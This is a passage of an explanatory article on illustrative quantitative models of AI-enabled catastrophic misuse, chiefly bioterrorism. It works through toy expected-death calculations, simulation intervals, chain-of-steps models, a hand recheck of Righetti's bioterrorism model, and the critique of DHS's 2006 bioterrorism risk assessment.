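# Illustrative quantitative models of catastrophic AI-enabled misuse, and their use with policymakers

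## What an illustrative risk model is

An illustrative risk model is a short calculation that shows how the size of a danger depends on a few assumptions. Researchers and officials use such models to discuss catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence (AI), in which somebody uses an AI system to help cause harm on a very large scale. The usual example is a biological attack. These attacks are very rare, so officials cannot look up how much AI adds to the danger in statistics like those kept for road accidents. A modeller can instead give them a formula with a few adjustable inputs, such as how many people are capable of an attack and how many of them would try. Some of these formulas appear in reports, some run web calculators with sliders, and others provide the background for tabletop exercises, which are facilitated discussions in which officials respond to an unfolding fictional event.

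Authors differ on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, refers to several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for the research non-profit GovAI, gives more than 100,000 deaths as an example. A risk model's arithmetic works the same way with either threshold.

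### A toy calculation

This example uses an unnamed hazard, meaning a source of possible harm. Every number in it is invented and was chosen only because it is round. A million people are capable of an attack, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of trying in a given year. One attempt in ten succeeds, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people.

| All values invented | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
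| Capable people | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Yearly chance that each one tries | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| *Attempts per year, on average* | *0.1* | *1* |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 10% |
| *Successes per year, on average* | *0.01* | *0.1* |
| Deaths from one success | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| *Expected deaths per year* | *1,000* | *10,000* |

The rows in ordinary type hold the parameters, the numbers that the model's user must supply. The rows in italics are calculated by multiplication. Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the deaths it would cause, averaged over the possible outcomes. The unit is deaths per year, just as multiplying a yearly chance of damage by its cost in euros gives euros per year.

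The 1,000 expected deaths in the left-hand column are the baseline, the model's estimate of the risk without the AI capability in question. The AI system in the right-hand column makes ten times as many people capable, so expected deaths rise tenfold. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of success from using an AI system instead of other available tools, such as a search engine. Here nine million people receive uplift, and their chance of success rises from zero to 10%. If an AI system instead raised the original million people's chance from 10% to 20%, expected deaths would only double, to 2,000. The table also assumes that the nine million newly capable people are just as likely to try as the original million.

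### Why 1,000 expected deaths is not a usual year

In the left-hand column's scenario, this hazard kills nobody in about 99 years out of 100 and kills 100,000 people in the remaining year. No year has 1,000 deaths, and a century has a 37% chance of passing without a successful attack.

Specialists in nuclear safety met this problem decades ago. In *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, Beninson and Lindell took an estimate from a German reactor study that 25 reactors have a 5 in 10 billion chance, over one year, of an accident with a collective radiation dose of at least 420 million man-rem (a unit that adds up the doses of everyone exposed). Multiplying the two numbers gives an average of about 0.2 man-rem. But the outcome is either zero or 420 million, so "the expectation value will never occur", they wrote. They also measured how poorly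 the average represents the outcomes, using the standard deviation, which is how far outcomes typically lie from their average. For a rare event with probability P, the standard deviation is about 1/√P times the average. That is about 10 times the average in the toy calculation, where P is 1%, and about 45,000 times for the 25 reactors.

Beninson and Lindell accepted averages for some uses. The expected number of traffic accidents is close to the number that will happen, so a health ministry can use it to plan hospital beds. If the ministry planned beds for the toy hazard's average of 1,000 casualties a year, they would sit empty for decades and then run out within days.

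Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected for a related reason to the common formula that risk is probability times consequence. The product can give an unlikely disaster the same score as a frequent small loss. They preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence, and defined it as a list of everything that could go wrong, with the likelihood and consequence of each. The list can be plotted as a curve that shows the chance of reaching each level of damage. The toy calculation has only one entry, so its curve is a single step, with a 1% chance of reaching any given toll up to 100,000 and no chance of exceeding 100,000. A serious analysis would include smaller and larger outbreaks. Expected deaths are still useful for comparing two versions of one model, but anyone who quotes them should also give the probability and the death toll.

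### Ranges and simulations

So far each parameter has had one value. Kaplan (1981) argued in *On the Method of Discrete Probability Distributions in Risk and Reliability Calculations* that where a value is uncertain, the modeller should replace it with a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each value or range of values the parameter might take.

Suppose a modeller is unsure about two parameters in the toy model. She thinks it 90% likely that the yearly chance of an attempt lies between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 1 million, and 90% likely that a success would kill between 10,000 and 1 million people. Each of these ranges is a 90% credible interval. Running the model with both low values gives 10 expected deaths a year, and running it with both high values gives 100,000. That range is too wide to be a 90% interval for the answer, because two extreme values seldom occur together.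 A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain parameter from its distribution, runs the model and records the result, then repeats the process many thousands of times. The middle 90% of the results is the interval for the answer. If the two distributions are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale and the draws are independent, that interval runs from about 40 to about 26,000 expected deaths a year.

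Half of those runs come out below 1,000, the old answer, but their average is about 7,100 because a few very high results pull it up. Two people could therefore honestly report different figures from the same model, 1,000 as the middle result or 7,100 as the average. Righetti made 100,000 draws from a six-parameter model of bioterrorism and found a middle value of 2,000 expected deaths a year, with a 90% interval of 146 to 35,000. Such intervals describe uncertainty about the average yearly toll, not next year's toll, which is still most likely to be zero.

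Simulation also does not improve the inputs, so the interval from 40 to 26,000 is as invented as the ranges used to produce it.

### Four kinds of number

Readers of such a model need to know where each number came from. Measured numbers come from counting or experiments, and elicited numbers come from asking people for their judgement under a set procedure. Modellers calculate some numbers from other numbers. They also stipulate some, meaning they assume a value for the sake of a scenario without claiming that it is likely.

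Righetti's report contains all four. The number of Americans who earn a bachelor's degree in science or engineering each year comes from official statistics, and judgements of how long a would-be attacker would keep trying come from a survey. His estimate that 89,000 people could make a known virus today comes from multiplying other figures. His main scenario begins with a trial in which AI raises the share of science graduates who complete a difficult laboratory task by ten percentage points. He stipulates that result to ask what would follow from it.

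In practice, models mix these kinds of values. Righetti estimates the number of graduates worldwide by multiplying a measured count of American graduates by a factor he chose after looking at several proxies, so the estimate is only as reliable as that factor. Authors also add their own judgements. These most resemble elicited values, but they come from one person with no elicitation procedure, so they deserve less trust.

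The word "probability" can similarly mean two different things. Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. They measured belief by imagining a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons: someone who is as confident of an event as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower assigns it a probability of 0.632. People can use this scale even for events that have never happened. A 1 in 10 million chance of an attempt could therefore be a frequency, if somebody had counted attempts, or an expert's degree of belief. In the toy calculation it is neither, because nobody has counted attempts or believes the figure.

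### When a number is illustrative

A number is illustrative when its author uses it to show what follows from certain assumptions, without claiming that it is close to the true value. Someone who gives an estimate does make that claim. If only 50,000 people turned out to be capable of the toy attack, an estimate of one million would be wrong by a factor of twenty, but the toy calculation would contain no error.

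A simple model can still be meant as an estimate rather than an illustration. Righetti calls his model simple, and it is, but he writes "I estimate" before its results and had eleven reviewers supply their own figures for comparison. In the same report, he captions a diagram of attackers' skills as "purely illustrative". An author can also call a figure illustrative but still use it as an estimate, for example by recommending a law because the figure is high.

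Some numbers are harder to classify because they combine real data with assumptions. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, used data from an OpenAI study that gave 100 people five written planning tasks, half of them with internet access only and half with a chatbot as well. Experts scored the accuracy of the answers from 0 to 10. Walsh treated the scores as stand-ins for the chance of success at each of five steps and ran 10,000 simulations. The average chance of completing all five steps was 0.5% without the chatbot and 1.7% with it. He then set the consequence "notionally" at 100,000 deaths, which gave 500 expected deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it.

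Those two death figures are illustrative because both are calculated from an assumed death toll of 100,000. Their ratio, 3.4, doesn't depend on that assumption, because the 100,000 cancels out. But it does depend on treating a mark out of ten as a probability, and Walsh himself notes that developing a plan is different from carrying it out. He also reports that OpenAI's researchers found no statistically significant difference between their two groups. The ratio is therefore weak evidence about real attacks. The 500 deaths also can't be compared with the toy model's 1,000 a year. Walsh's model has no parameter for how often anyone attempts an attack, so it gives deaths per scenario.

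A forecast can also depend on something that may never happen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey about large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The researchers stipulated that condition, but the 1.5% was a sincere estimate of the risk if it were met. Quoting the figure without the condition changes the claim. An OpenAI model met the condition by April 2025, although most participants had not expected this until after 2030. From then on, the 1.5% applied to the actual world, though it was still a judgement that could be wrong.

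The opposite case is a real epidemic model that produced a fictional death toll. *Event 201 Model* (Rivers, 2019) used differential equations, a standard tool of epidemiology, to simulate the spread of an imaginary virus for Event 201, a pandemic exercise held in New York in October 2019. The simulated death toll was 65 million. Rivers intended to show realistically how a new disease could become a pandemic without adequate control. The organisers repeated in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) that they had made no prediction. The 65 million is therefore as illustrative as the toy model's 1,000, even though the mathematics behind it is better. A critic could still fault the equations, because Rivers claimed that they modelled the spread of the disease realistically.

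### The decisions such models should inform

One such decision is whether to release an AI model. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, want risk models good enough to support yes-or-no decisions about development and deployment. They point to American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies, by contrast, mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, without specifying how much harm would follow.

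A company or regulator may also have to decide which safeguards to require before release. Righetti calculates his scenarios without safeguards so that decision-makers can see what there is to prevent. Governments also rank dangers against one another. Britain's National Risk Register places each on a grid of likelihood and impact, so an entry for the toy hazard would need the 1% and the 100,000 separately, not their product of 1,000. For any of these decisions, an illustrative model can show which parameter matters most, but it cannot show that a risk has crossed a threshold, which requires an estimate.

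The record of past attacks puts only a loose upper bound on the risk, though relying on it would be simpler. Righetti notes that terrorists have not yet deliberately caused an epidemic, and Murray and colleagues accept that the lack of recent biological attacks limits how high the risk can be. If the yearly chance of an event were 10%, the chance of fifty years without one would be about 1 in 200. At 1% a year it would be 61%, and at 0.1% it would be 95%, so the record does little to distinguish between two risks that differ tenfold. The record also comes almost entirely from years before capable AI, and Murray and colleagues found little data on harm directly traceable to AI systems.

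The record of past attacks also doesn't explain why there have been so few. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet attacks are extremely rare, which suggests that few people with the skill to attack want to. How much AI adds to the risk depends on whether skill or intent is scarce. In the toy calculation, one success a century could come from a million capable people who succeed one time in ten, or from ten million who succeed one time in a hundred. Both cases would leave the same record on average, but an AI system that raised everybody's chance of success to 20% would double the risk in the first and multiply it by twenty in the second.

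## Multiplying a chain of steps from intent to harm

The toy calculation gives every attempt a single 10% chance of success. Modellers often split that chance into steps because an attacker has to get several things right in a row, and AI might help with only some of them. If an attempt has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it succeeds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25% of the time. An AI system that made one step certain would double that to 12.5%. The multiplication is correct only if each 50% applies to people who have already passed the earlier steps, which is harder to ensure than it looks.

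### Strong actors, weak actors and the length of the chain

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a chain of steps to compare biohackers, disgruntled postdocs and bad governments as sources of a biological disaster. An actor has to pass every step to cause harm. Each actor has a level of power, a single number that stands for everything that makes success more likely. They assumed that power follows a power law, so the number of actors falls by the same factor each time power rises tenfold, and weak actors far outnumber strong ones. They also assumed that an actor's chance of passing a step rises with power along a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts near zero and levels off near 100%.

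With x for power and N for the number of steps, one simple way to write the model is:

- Number of actors with power above x: C ÷ x^α
- Chance of passing one step: p(x) = x ÷ (x + c)
- Chance of passing all N steps: p(x)^N

C sets the overall number of actors, and α sets how quickly that number falls as power rises. The second formula is one of many that give an S-shaped curve, in this case when power is on a logarithmic scale. It is easy to work with by hand because an actor whose power equals c has a 50% chance at each step. The table below uses α = 1 and c = 100, and its numbers are invented, like those in the toy calculation. The last four columns give the expected number of successes if every actor tries once.

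| Power | Actors | Chance at one step | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1% | 9,901 | 98 | 0.0001 | almost 0 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9% | 9,091 | 826 | 0.6 | 0.000004 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 313 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91% | 909 | 826 | 621 | 386 |

With one step, the thousand strongest actors account for only 4% of the successes, and the million weakest are the largest source. The strongest actors' share rises to 98% with ten steps because their advantage multiplies at each step. An actor in the top group is about 92 times as likely to pass a step as an actor in the bottom group, which isn't enough to make up for being outnumbered 1,000 to 1. Over two steps, the advantage is 92 × 92, or about 8,400, which outweighs the difference in numbers. Each further step multiplies the advantage by another 92, while the numbers of actors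 stay the same.

The formulas also give the level of power at which the most successes occur. A group of actors that is 1% more powerful than another is about α% smaller, but each member's chance p of passing a single step is (1 − p)% higher in relative terms, so the chance of passing all N steps is N(1 − p)% higher. The two effects cancel where p = 1 − α/N. With α = 1 and ten steps, the most likely culprit has a 90% chance at each step. With two steps the figure is 50%, and with one step it falls to zero, so the weakest actors are the most likely culprits.

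Sandberg and Nelson reached the same two conclusions. If a disaster happened, the perpetrator would probably be a powerful actor, but weaker actors could quickly become the likelier source as the number of necessary steps fell. Montague (2023) summarises the 2020 paper as arguing that amateurs and students are each a very small threat but together make up most of the danger, which is true in the model only when the chain of steps is short.

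Montague also notes Sandberg and Nelson's caveat that one step much harder than the rest might overturn the conclusion about who is most dangerous. This happens in the toy version if the single step in the table is replaced with a harder one that has a sharper threshold, p(x) = x² ÷ (x² + 1,000²). The four groups then produce about 1, 10, 99 and 500 successes, so the strongest group leads by a wide margin even though the chain has only one step. To tell who is dangerous, a modeller therefore needs to know how hard each step is and how sharply power improves the odds, as well as the number of steps. Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors most.

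### Six factors and three groups of people

The table assumes that every actor tries. Righetti drops that assumption in his model of bioterrorism and adds a separate factor for intent. He also replaces the continuous scale of power with three groups: people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and others. His full formula is:

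Expected deaths per year = (A × L × O × R, added up over the three groups) × E × D

A is the number of people in a group who could afford the equipment. L is the share of them who would succeed at the laboratory work under good conditions, and O is the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside a proper laboratory, including the police. R is the radicalisation rate, the yearly chance that a person sets out to cause an epidemic and puts in at least a month of effort. E, for escalation, is the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

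The model covers only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. Righetti chose them because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. The choice is controversial. Righetti quotes Montague's view that such people lack the resources and that small ideological organisations are the most relevant actors. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, the blogger almauroni quotes a similar complaint from Nelson, now writing with Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, that the field is "overly focused" on the lone-wolf virus terrorist and neglects states and terrorist groups. Because the model leaves out these other actors, its results are better read as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

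L averages over how long people persist, because those who keep trying for longer are more likely to succeed. Righetti illustrates this with ten imaginary plotters, of whom eight give up after a month and two continue for three months. A month of effort gives a 10% chance of success and three months give 50%, so he expects 8 × 10% + 2 × 50% = 1.8 successes. If AI lets everyone do three months' work in one, all ten have a 50% chance and the expected number rises to 5. All of the gain comes from the eight who give up after a month.

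In his main scenario, an AI system produces the ten-point gain for STEM graduates in the laboratory trial and helps people write operational plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. The next table gives the inputs from his summary, with an arrow where the scenario changes them.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
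| L: laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| R: attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| E: escalation | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D: deaths | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Righetti estimates a 0.15% yearly chance of a lone wolf causing an epidemic without the AI system (90% credible interval 0.02% to 1.4%), and about 1.0% with it (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). Both sets of figures account for existing defences, such as the police, through O, but assume no additional safeguards.

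### Recomputing the results by hand

A reader can check most of this with a calculator. For the PhDs at baseline, 150,000 × 20% × 67% gives 20,100 people who could carry out an attack, and multiplying by 0.3 per million gives 0.0060 attacks a year. The STEM graduates add 0.0020 and the others 0.0007, for a total of 0.0087 attacks a year, or about one every 115 years. Multiplying by E gives a 0.17% yearly chance of an epidemic, and multiplying that by D gives about 4,300 expected deaths a year.

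| | Baseline: printed | Baseline: by hand | With AI: printed | With AI: by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who could do it | 89,000 | 152,000 | 981,000 | 1,430,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 0.17% | 1.05% | 1.4% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 4,300 | 14,000 | 34,000 |

AI multiplies the risk by a similar amount in both methods, eightfold in the hand calculation and sevenfold in the simulation. Their estimates of the absolute level of risk differ, most of all for deaths. Even Righetti's printed probability does not produce his printed death figure, since 0.15% × 2.5 million is 3,750.

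The appendix suggests why. It describes D as lognormal (bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale), and the 90% interval for D is 0.1 million to 10 million deaths. A lognormal curve with that interval has a median of 1 million but an average of about 2.7 million. So the 2.5 million in the table looks like an average, while Righetti's text confirms that the 2,000 deaths is a median. Multiplying 0.15% by the median of 1 million gives 1,500, which is closer to 2,000. The same method gives 10,500 in the AI scenario, where he reports 14,000. Both results are a quarter below his figures, and the report doesn't explain the remaining gap.

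The same mixture of averages and medians probably explains the gap in the number of people. Righetti's range for the laboratory success of STEM graduates is 0.1% to 4%. If the distribution is lognormal, the average is about 1.2% and the median only 0.6%; he gives 1%. A more detailed table lists 22,000 PhDs, 100,000 STEM graduates and 49,000 others who could succeed. These add up to 171,000, but the total printed beneath them is 89,000. Separate averages add up to the average of the total, but the median of the total is usually lower when the distributions have long upper tails. The smaller gaps in the yearly chance, 0.17% against 0.15% and 1.4% against 1.05%, could come from rounding and the same mixture.

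His second scenario offers a good test of this explanation. In it, technology also makes an outbreak more likely to take hold, and the printed value of E rises from 20% to 30%. That should raise the yearly chance from 1.05% to about 1.6%, but Righetti reports 1.3%. His intervals for E are 10% to 40% before the change and 10% to 60% after it. On lognormal curves their medians are 20% and 24.5%, and 1.05% × 24.5 ÷ 20 is 1.3%. (This scenario also has deadlier epidemics, and its expected deaths come to 52,000 a year.)

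Using an average instead of a median changes the estimate substantially. If Righetti's simulated results followed a lognormal curve with his interval of 146 to 35,000, their average would be about 9,000 rather than 2,000. At $8.75 million per life, he values the 12,000 extra deaths a year in the AI scenario at roughly $100 billion. The hand calculation gives 30,000 extra deaths, or about $260 billion.

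The summary table also mislabels O as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", and the appendix repeats the error. Righetti's text defines O as the share who succeed, and his detailed table calls it a success rate. The arithmetic in that table confirms this definition, since 33,000 PhDs pass the laboratory stage and about two thirds of them, 22,000, remain after the operational stage. If two thirds had been caught, only 11,000 would remain.

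A reader who took the label at face value would probably not notice the mistake, because the final answer barely changes. If 67% of PhDs and 33% of everyone else are caught, the yearly chance of an epidemic is still 0.17%. But PhDs' share of the risk falls from 70% on the correct reading to 36% on the wrong one, which would badly mislead a government trying to decide whom to watch.

The value of O for the less expert groups also varies within the report. It is 33% in the executive summary and 26% in later tables, but according to the text, Righetti settled on 50% for the relevant population. The first two might again be something like an average and a median, since a lognormal curve running from 10% to 70% has an average of about 32% and a median of 26%. The 50% has no such explanation, and using it would raise the hand-calculated chance with AI from 1.4% to about 2% a year.

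Two more mismatches are harmless. The laboratory success of "others" is 0.1% in the summary and 0.05% in the detailed table, which looks like rounding. E is the product of three chances, 40% × 50% × 80% = 16%, which Righetti gives as approximately 20%.

The mismatch in R is more serious. The tables give STEM graduates a rate of 0.03 attempts per million people per year, or 1 in 33 million. In the appendix, Righetti concludes that the chance for a given person is 1 in a billion, thirty times lower. He then says that 20 million people would produce one attempt every 25 years, which implies 1 in 500 million. He does not reconcile these figures. The appendix mentions that he was still collecting forecasts, so it may contain an older estimate.

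This gap matters much more with AI than without it. If the hand calculation uses 1 in a billion for both of the less expert groups, with the PhDs unchanged and AI still doubling the rate, the baseline falls only from 0.17% to 0.12%, because PhDs cause most of that risk. The figure with AI falls from 1.4% to 0.3%, so AI multiplies the risk by about 2.4 instead of 8.

### How much of the increase comes from the trial

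The scenario starts from a trial result, but the trial concerns only one number in the table, the laboratory success of STEM graduates. Changing that number alone more than triples the yearly chance of an epidemic, from 0.17% to 0.57%. Righetti then assumes that the AI system also doubles the success of PhDs and multiplies the third group's success by ten, which raises the chance to 0.81%. Finally, he assumes that people who know they are more likely to succeed are more likely to try, so he doubles R for the two less expert groups, which raises the chance to 1.4%. This last assumption accounts for almost half of the total increase, and a laboratory trial could not test it.

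When Righetti raises only the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates to 10% in the simulation, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year, and raising only their R to 1 per million keeps them below 33,000. Raising both takes the figure above 100,000. He says such interactions are hard to measure and warns that a model that leaves them out could greatly underestimate the risk. This is a fair reason to include the effect on R, though the factor of two remains his own judgement.

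The AI scenario also shifts risk from the most capable groups to larger, less capable ones, much as a shorter chain does in Sandberg and Nelson's model. PhDs account for 70% of the hand-calculated risk at baseline and about 18% with AI, while the share from STEM graduates rises from 23% to 63%. In Righetti's results, the number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups he considers less likely to try.

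In a model like this, the hardest step is the one with the lowest probability of success, and help with that step can raise the risk most. For STEM graduates, L is 1% and O is 33%, so perfect help with the laboratory work could multiply their risk by up to 100, and perfect help with the operational part by no more than 3. The experts Righetti interviewed were wary of relying too heavily on the idea of a single hardest step. Many said that no one step blocks every attempt today and that removing one would not make success certain. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with its own holes.

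### When success at one step makes the next more likely

Modellers who multiply chances from different sources usually treat the steps as independent, meaning that success at one gives no information about success at the next. The correct rule for two steps is:

P(both) = P(first) × P(second, given success at the first)

Suppose 1,000 people attempt a task with two steps. A hundred of them are skilled and have an 80% chance at each step. The other 900 have a 5% chance. The average chance of passing each step, taken alone, is 12.5%. Multiplying the averages gives 1.6%, or 16 people who pass both.

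The true number is about 66. Of the skilled people, 64 pass both steps, and so do two of the others. The first step works as a filter. Of the 125 people who pass it, 80 are skilled, so 53% of the group pass the second step. The error grows with the length of the chain. With five steps, multiplying the averages would predict 0.03 successes, but the true number would be 33.

This is one reason to distrust an argument that an event must be very unlikely because it requires many things to go right. An analyst who gives each of four steps a 70% chance gets 24% overall, while one who divides the same task into ten steps and still gives each 70% gets 3%. Righetti calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. He made the four-step calculation for the operational part of his model, but adjusted the result upwards because people who have passed the laboratory stage are likely to be unusually able or determined.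 He compares them to a surgeon who has succeeded at ten operations and is probably better than average, so the eleventh is less risky than surgeons' overall record suggests. He adds that the adjustment would be unnecessary if people passed the laboratory stage mostly by luck.

Sandberg and Nelson also call their steps independent, but they avoid this mistake because the steps are independent only for an actor of given power. Across the whole population, success at one step still predicts success at the next, because strong actors tend to pass both. The five-step column of the power table totals 934 successes. Applying the average chance of success at one step (2.2%) to every actor at all five steps would predict 0.006. Righetti's three groups capture some of the same effect, but each group still mixes people of very different ability, so he needs the adjustment to O.

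AI complicates that adjustment because it changes who passes the first step. If an AI system raises the unskilled people's chance at the first step from 5% to 50% but doesn't help with the second, 530 of the 1,000 people pass the first step, most of them unskilled. Only 86 or 87 pass both, so the chance of passing the second step after passing the first falls from 53% to 16%. A modeller who updated the first chance but left the second at 53% would predict 281 successes, more than three times the correct number.

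Righetti leaves O unchanged in his AI scenario, but he justifies this in a footnote. The people who reach the operational stage are less able than before, while the AI system also helps them with that stage, and he argues that these two effects roughly cancel. The argument depends on the AI system passing both of his tests. If it helped only in the laboratory, O should fall, and copying the 33% from the baseline would exaggerate the risk. He considered a formal correlation parameter and left it out to keep the model simple and easy to change. As a result, a user who changes L without reconsidering O can get a wrong answer, even though the formula is correct.

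Intent and ability may be connected as well. Several of Righetti's interviewees thought that people with more expertise would be more likely to try, because they know the option exists and expect to succeed. He gives PhDs ten times the R of STEM graduates partly for this reason. Within a group, though, the most able people could be less likely to try if they have the most to lose, and multiplying averages would then overstate the risk. The model also assumes a fixed route, so an attacker who meets an obstacle fails instead of looking for a way around it.

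Finally, errors in the parameter estimates can be correlated even when the steps are independent. The simulated range for the toy calculation, from about 40 to 26,000 expected deaths a year, assumed that errors in the chance of an attempt and in the death toll were independent. If the two errors were perfectly correlated, so that a modeller who was too low on one was equally too low on the other, the 90% interval would widen to between 10 and 100,000. In Righetti's model, an analyst who underestimates how easily PhDs succeed in the laboratory has probably underestimated STEM graduates too. A simulation that draws those two values independently lets the errors partly cancel, so its interval is too narrow.

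## Attackers who respond to defences

A chain model assumes a fixed sequence of steps with fixed probabilities. This suits a reactor, where strengthening a valve doesn't make a pump more likely to fail. But attackers can change their plans in response to a defence, so adding the defence can change the probabilities that the modeller used to assess it.

### Two routes to the same harm

Suppose attackers can choose between two routes, with invented success rates of 10% for Route 1 and 8% for Route 2. If 60% of them take Route 1 and 40% take Route 2, 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 8% = 9.2% of attempts succeed. A new defence cuts Route 1's success rate to 1%. If attackers keep to the 60/40 split, the overall success rate falls from 9.2% to 3.8%. If they always take the better route, they all move from Route 1 to Route 2, and the overall rate falls only from 10% to 8%.

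The defence lowers Route 1's chance of success by nine percentage points. If a one-point reduction takes the same resources on either route, the defender could instead split the nine points between them so that each route succeeds 4.5% of the time.

| Overall success | No new defence | 9 points off Route 1 | 5.5 points off Route 1, 3.5 off Route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers always split 60/40 | 9.2% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
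| Attackers take the better route | 10% | 8% | 4.5% |

Spreading the effort costs the defender 0.7 points if attackers never react and gains 3.5 points if they do.

Assuming fixed proportions can also understate the effect of AI. If an AI system raised the success rate of Route 2 from 8% to 20%, the overall success rate would rise by about half, from 9.2% to 14%, under a fixed 60/40 split. If attackers took the better route, the overall rate would double, from 10% to 20%.

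### The 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) faced this problem on a large scale. A 2004 presidential directive called for regular assessments to guide biodefence spending, and DHS completed the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. It ranked 28 biological agents by risk to help officials decide which agents to study and which medical countermeasures to develop.

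The assessment used an event tree, a chain model with branches. At each stage the tree splits into everything that could happen next, with a probability on each branch. Each path is one scenario. According to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of a later review, the tree had 17 stages and about a billion paths. Some stages were decisions by terrorists, such as the choice of target, and others were chances for the authorities to intervene. Experts supplied probabilities for both kinds of stage. For each biological agent, a computer sampled 500 versions of the tree and combined them with separate estimates of deaths.

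A typical scenario might have a probability of 1 in 10 billion and kill tens of thousands of people, so it added a few millionths of a death to an agent's expected toll. The agent with the most scenarios had 192,928. DHS divided every result by the total so that the 28 agents' averages added up to 1, and the main chart showed the resulting average and range for each agent.

DHS asked the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academies that advises the government, to review the method. The council's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), harshly criticised it and recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its deficiencies.

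The National Academies committee objected mainly to the experts' predictions of what terrorists would choose. It argued that for decisions this complex, those probabilities should be outputs of the analysis, but DHS had used them as inputs. If scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than they had thought, its estimated chance of being chosen would stay the same. The 60/40 split has the same fault. The experts' guesses also strongly affected the results, because they gave three of the 28 agents about 80% of the probability of selection. A reader of the final chart couldn't tell whether an agent ranked high because it was dangerous or because the experts expected terrorists to pick it.

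Five committee members illustrated the objection with an analogy in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), which imagines experts using the method before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to its using planes. Multiplying these by the deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. This is only partly fair to event trees. Dividing a danger into thousands of scenarios makes each one look negligible, but adding them up restores the total. The analogy works better as a point about motive. Al-Qaeda chose a plan that it expected to succeed, and a fixed probability ignores how expected success affects the choice.

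The committee also objected to dividing each result by the total. Suppose two agents cause 900 and 100 expected deaths a year, which the chart would show as 0.9 and 0.1. A programme that cut deaths from both agents by two thirds would save about 667 lives a year but leave the chart unchanged. In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said that its White House customers wanted relative rankings and that it had explained the calculation. The explanation it quoted gives the rule for dividing but not the total, which readers would need to recover the expected deaths. A relative ranking is enough for choosing which agent to study first, but not for deciding how much to spend on biodefence as a whole.

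Another dispute concerned repeated attacks. If each further attack evades the authorities with probability λ, a terrorist who has succeeded once can expect 1 ÷ (1 − λ) successes in total, or 10 when λ is 0.9. For the same λ, the formula in the 2006 assessment gave 1.25, and a replacement from DHS's contractor gave 91. DHS called the original a typographical error and the only real mathematical mistake the committee had found. It also said the mistake did not affect the published results, because it changed every agent's risk by the same factor, which cancelled out when each risk was divided by the total, the step the committee most wanted DHS to remove.

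DHS answered the main objection by saying that its intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they gave their probabilities. It reported that one committee member, Stephen Pollock, had accepted at a meeting that analysts could do this. Analysts probably can do it for the defences that exist when they are asked. An analyst who thinks hard about Routes 1 and 2 might correctly arrive at 60/40, but would have to be asked again after the defender strengthened Route 1. Officials comparing fifty possible defences would need fifty sets of judgements.

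### What the attacker knows

Gerald Brown, who had sat on the review committee, and Louis Anthony Cox continued the debate in the journal *Risk Analysis* with *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They criticised a formula that multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and its consequences. They argued that even unbiased, well-trained experts can give misleading probabilities, because attackers act on their own information, not the defender's.

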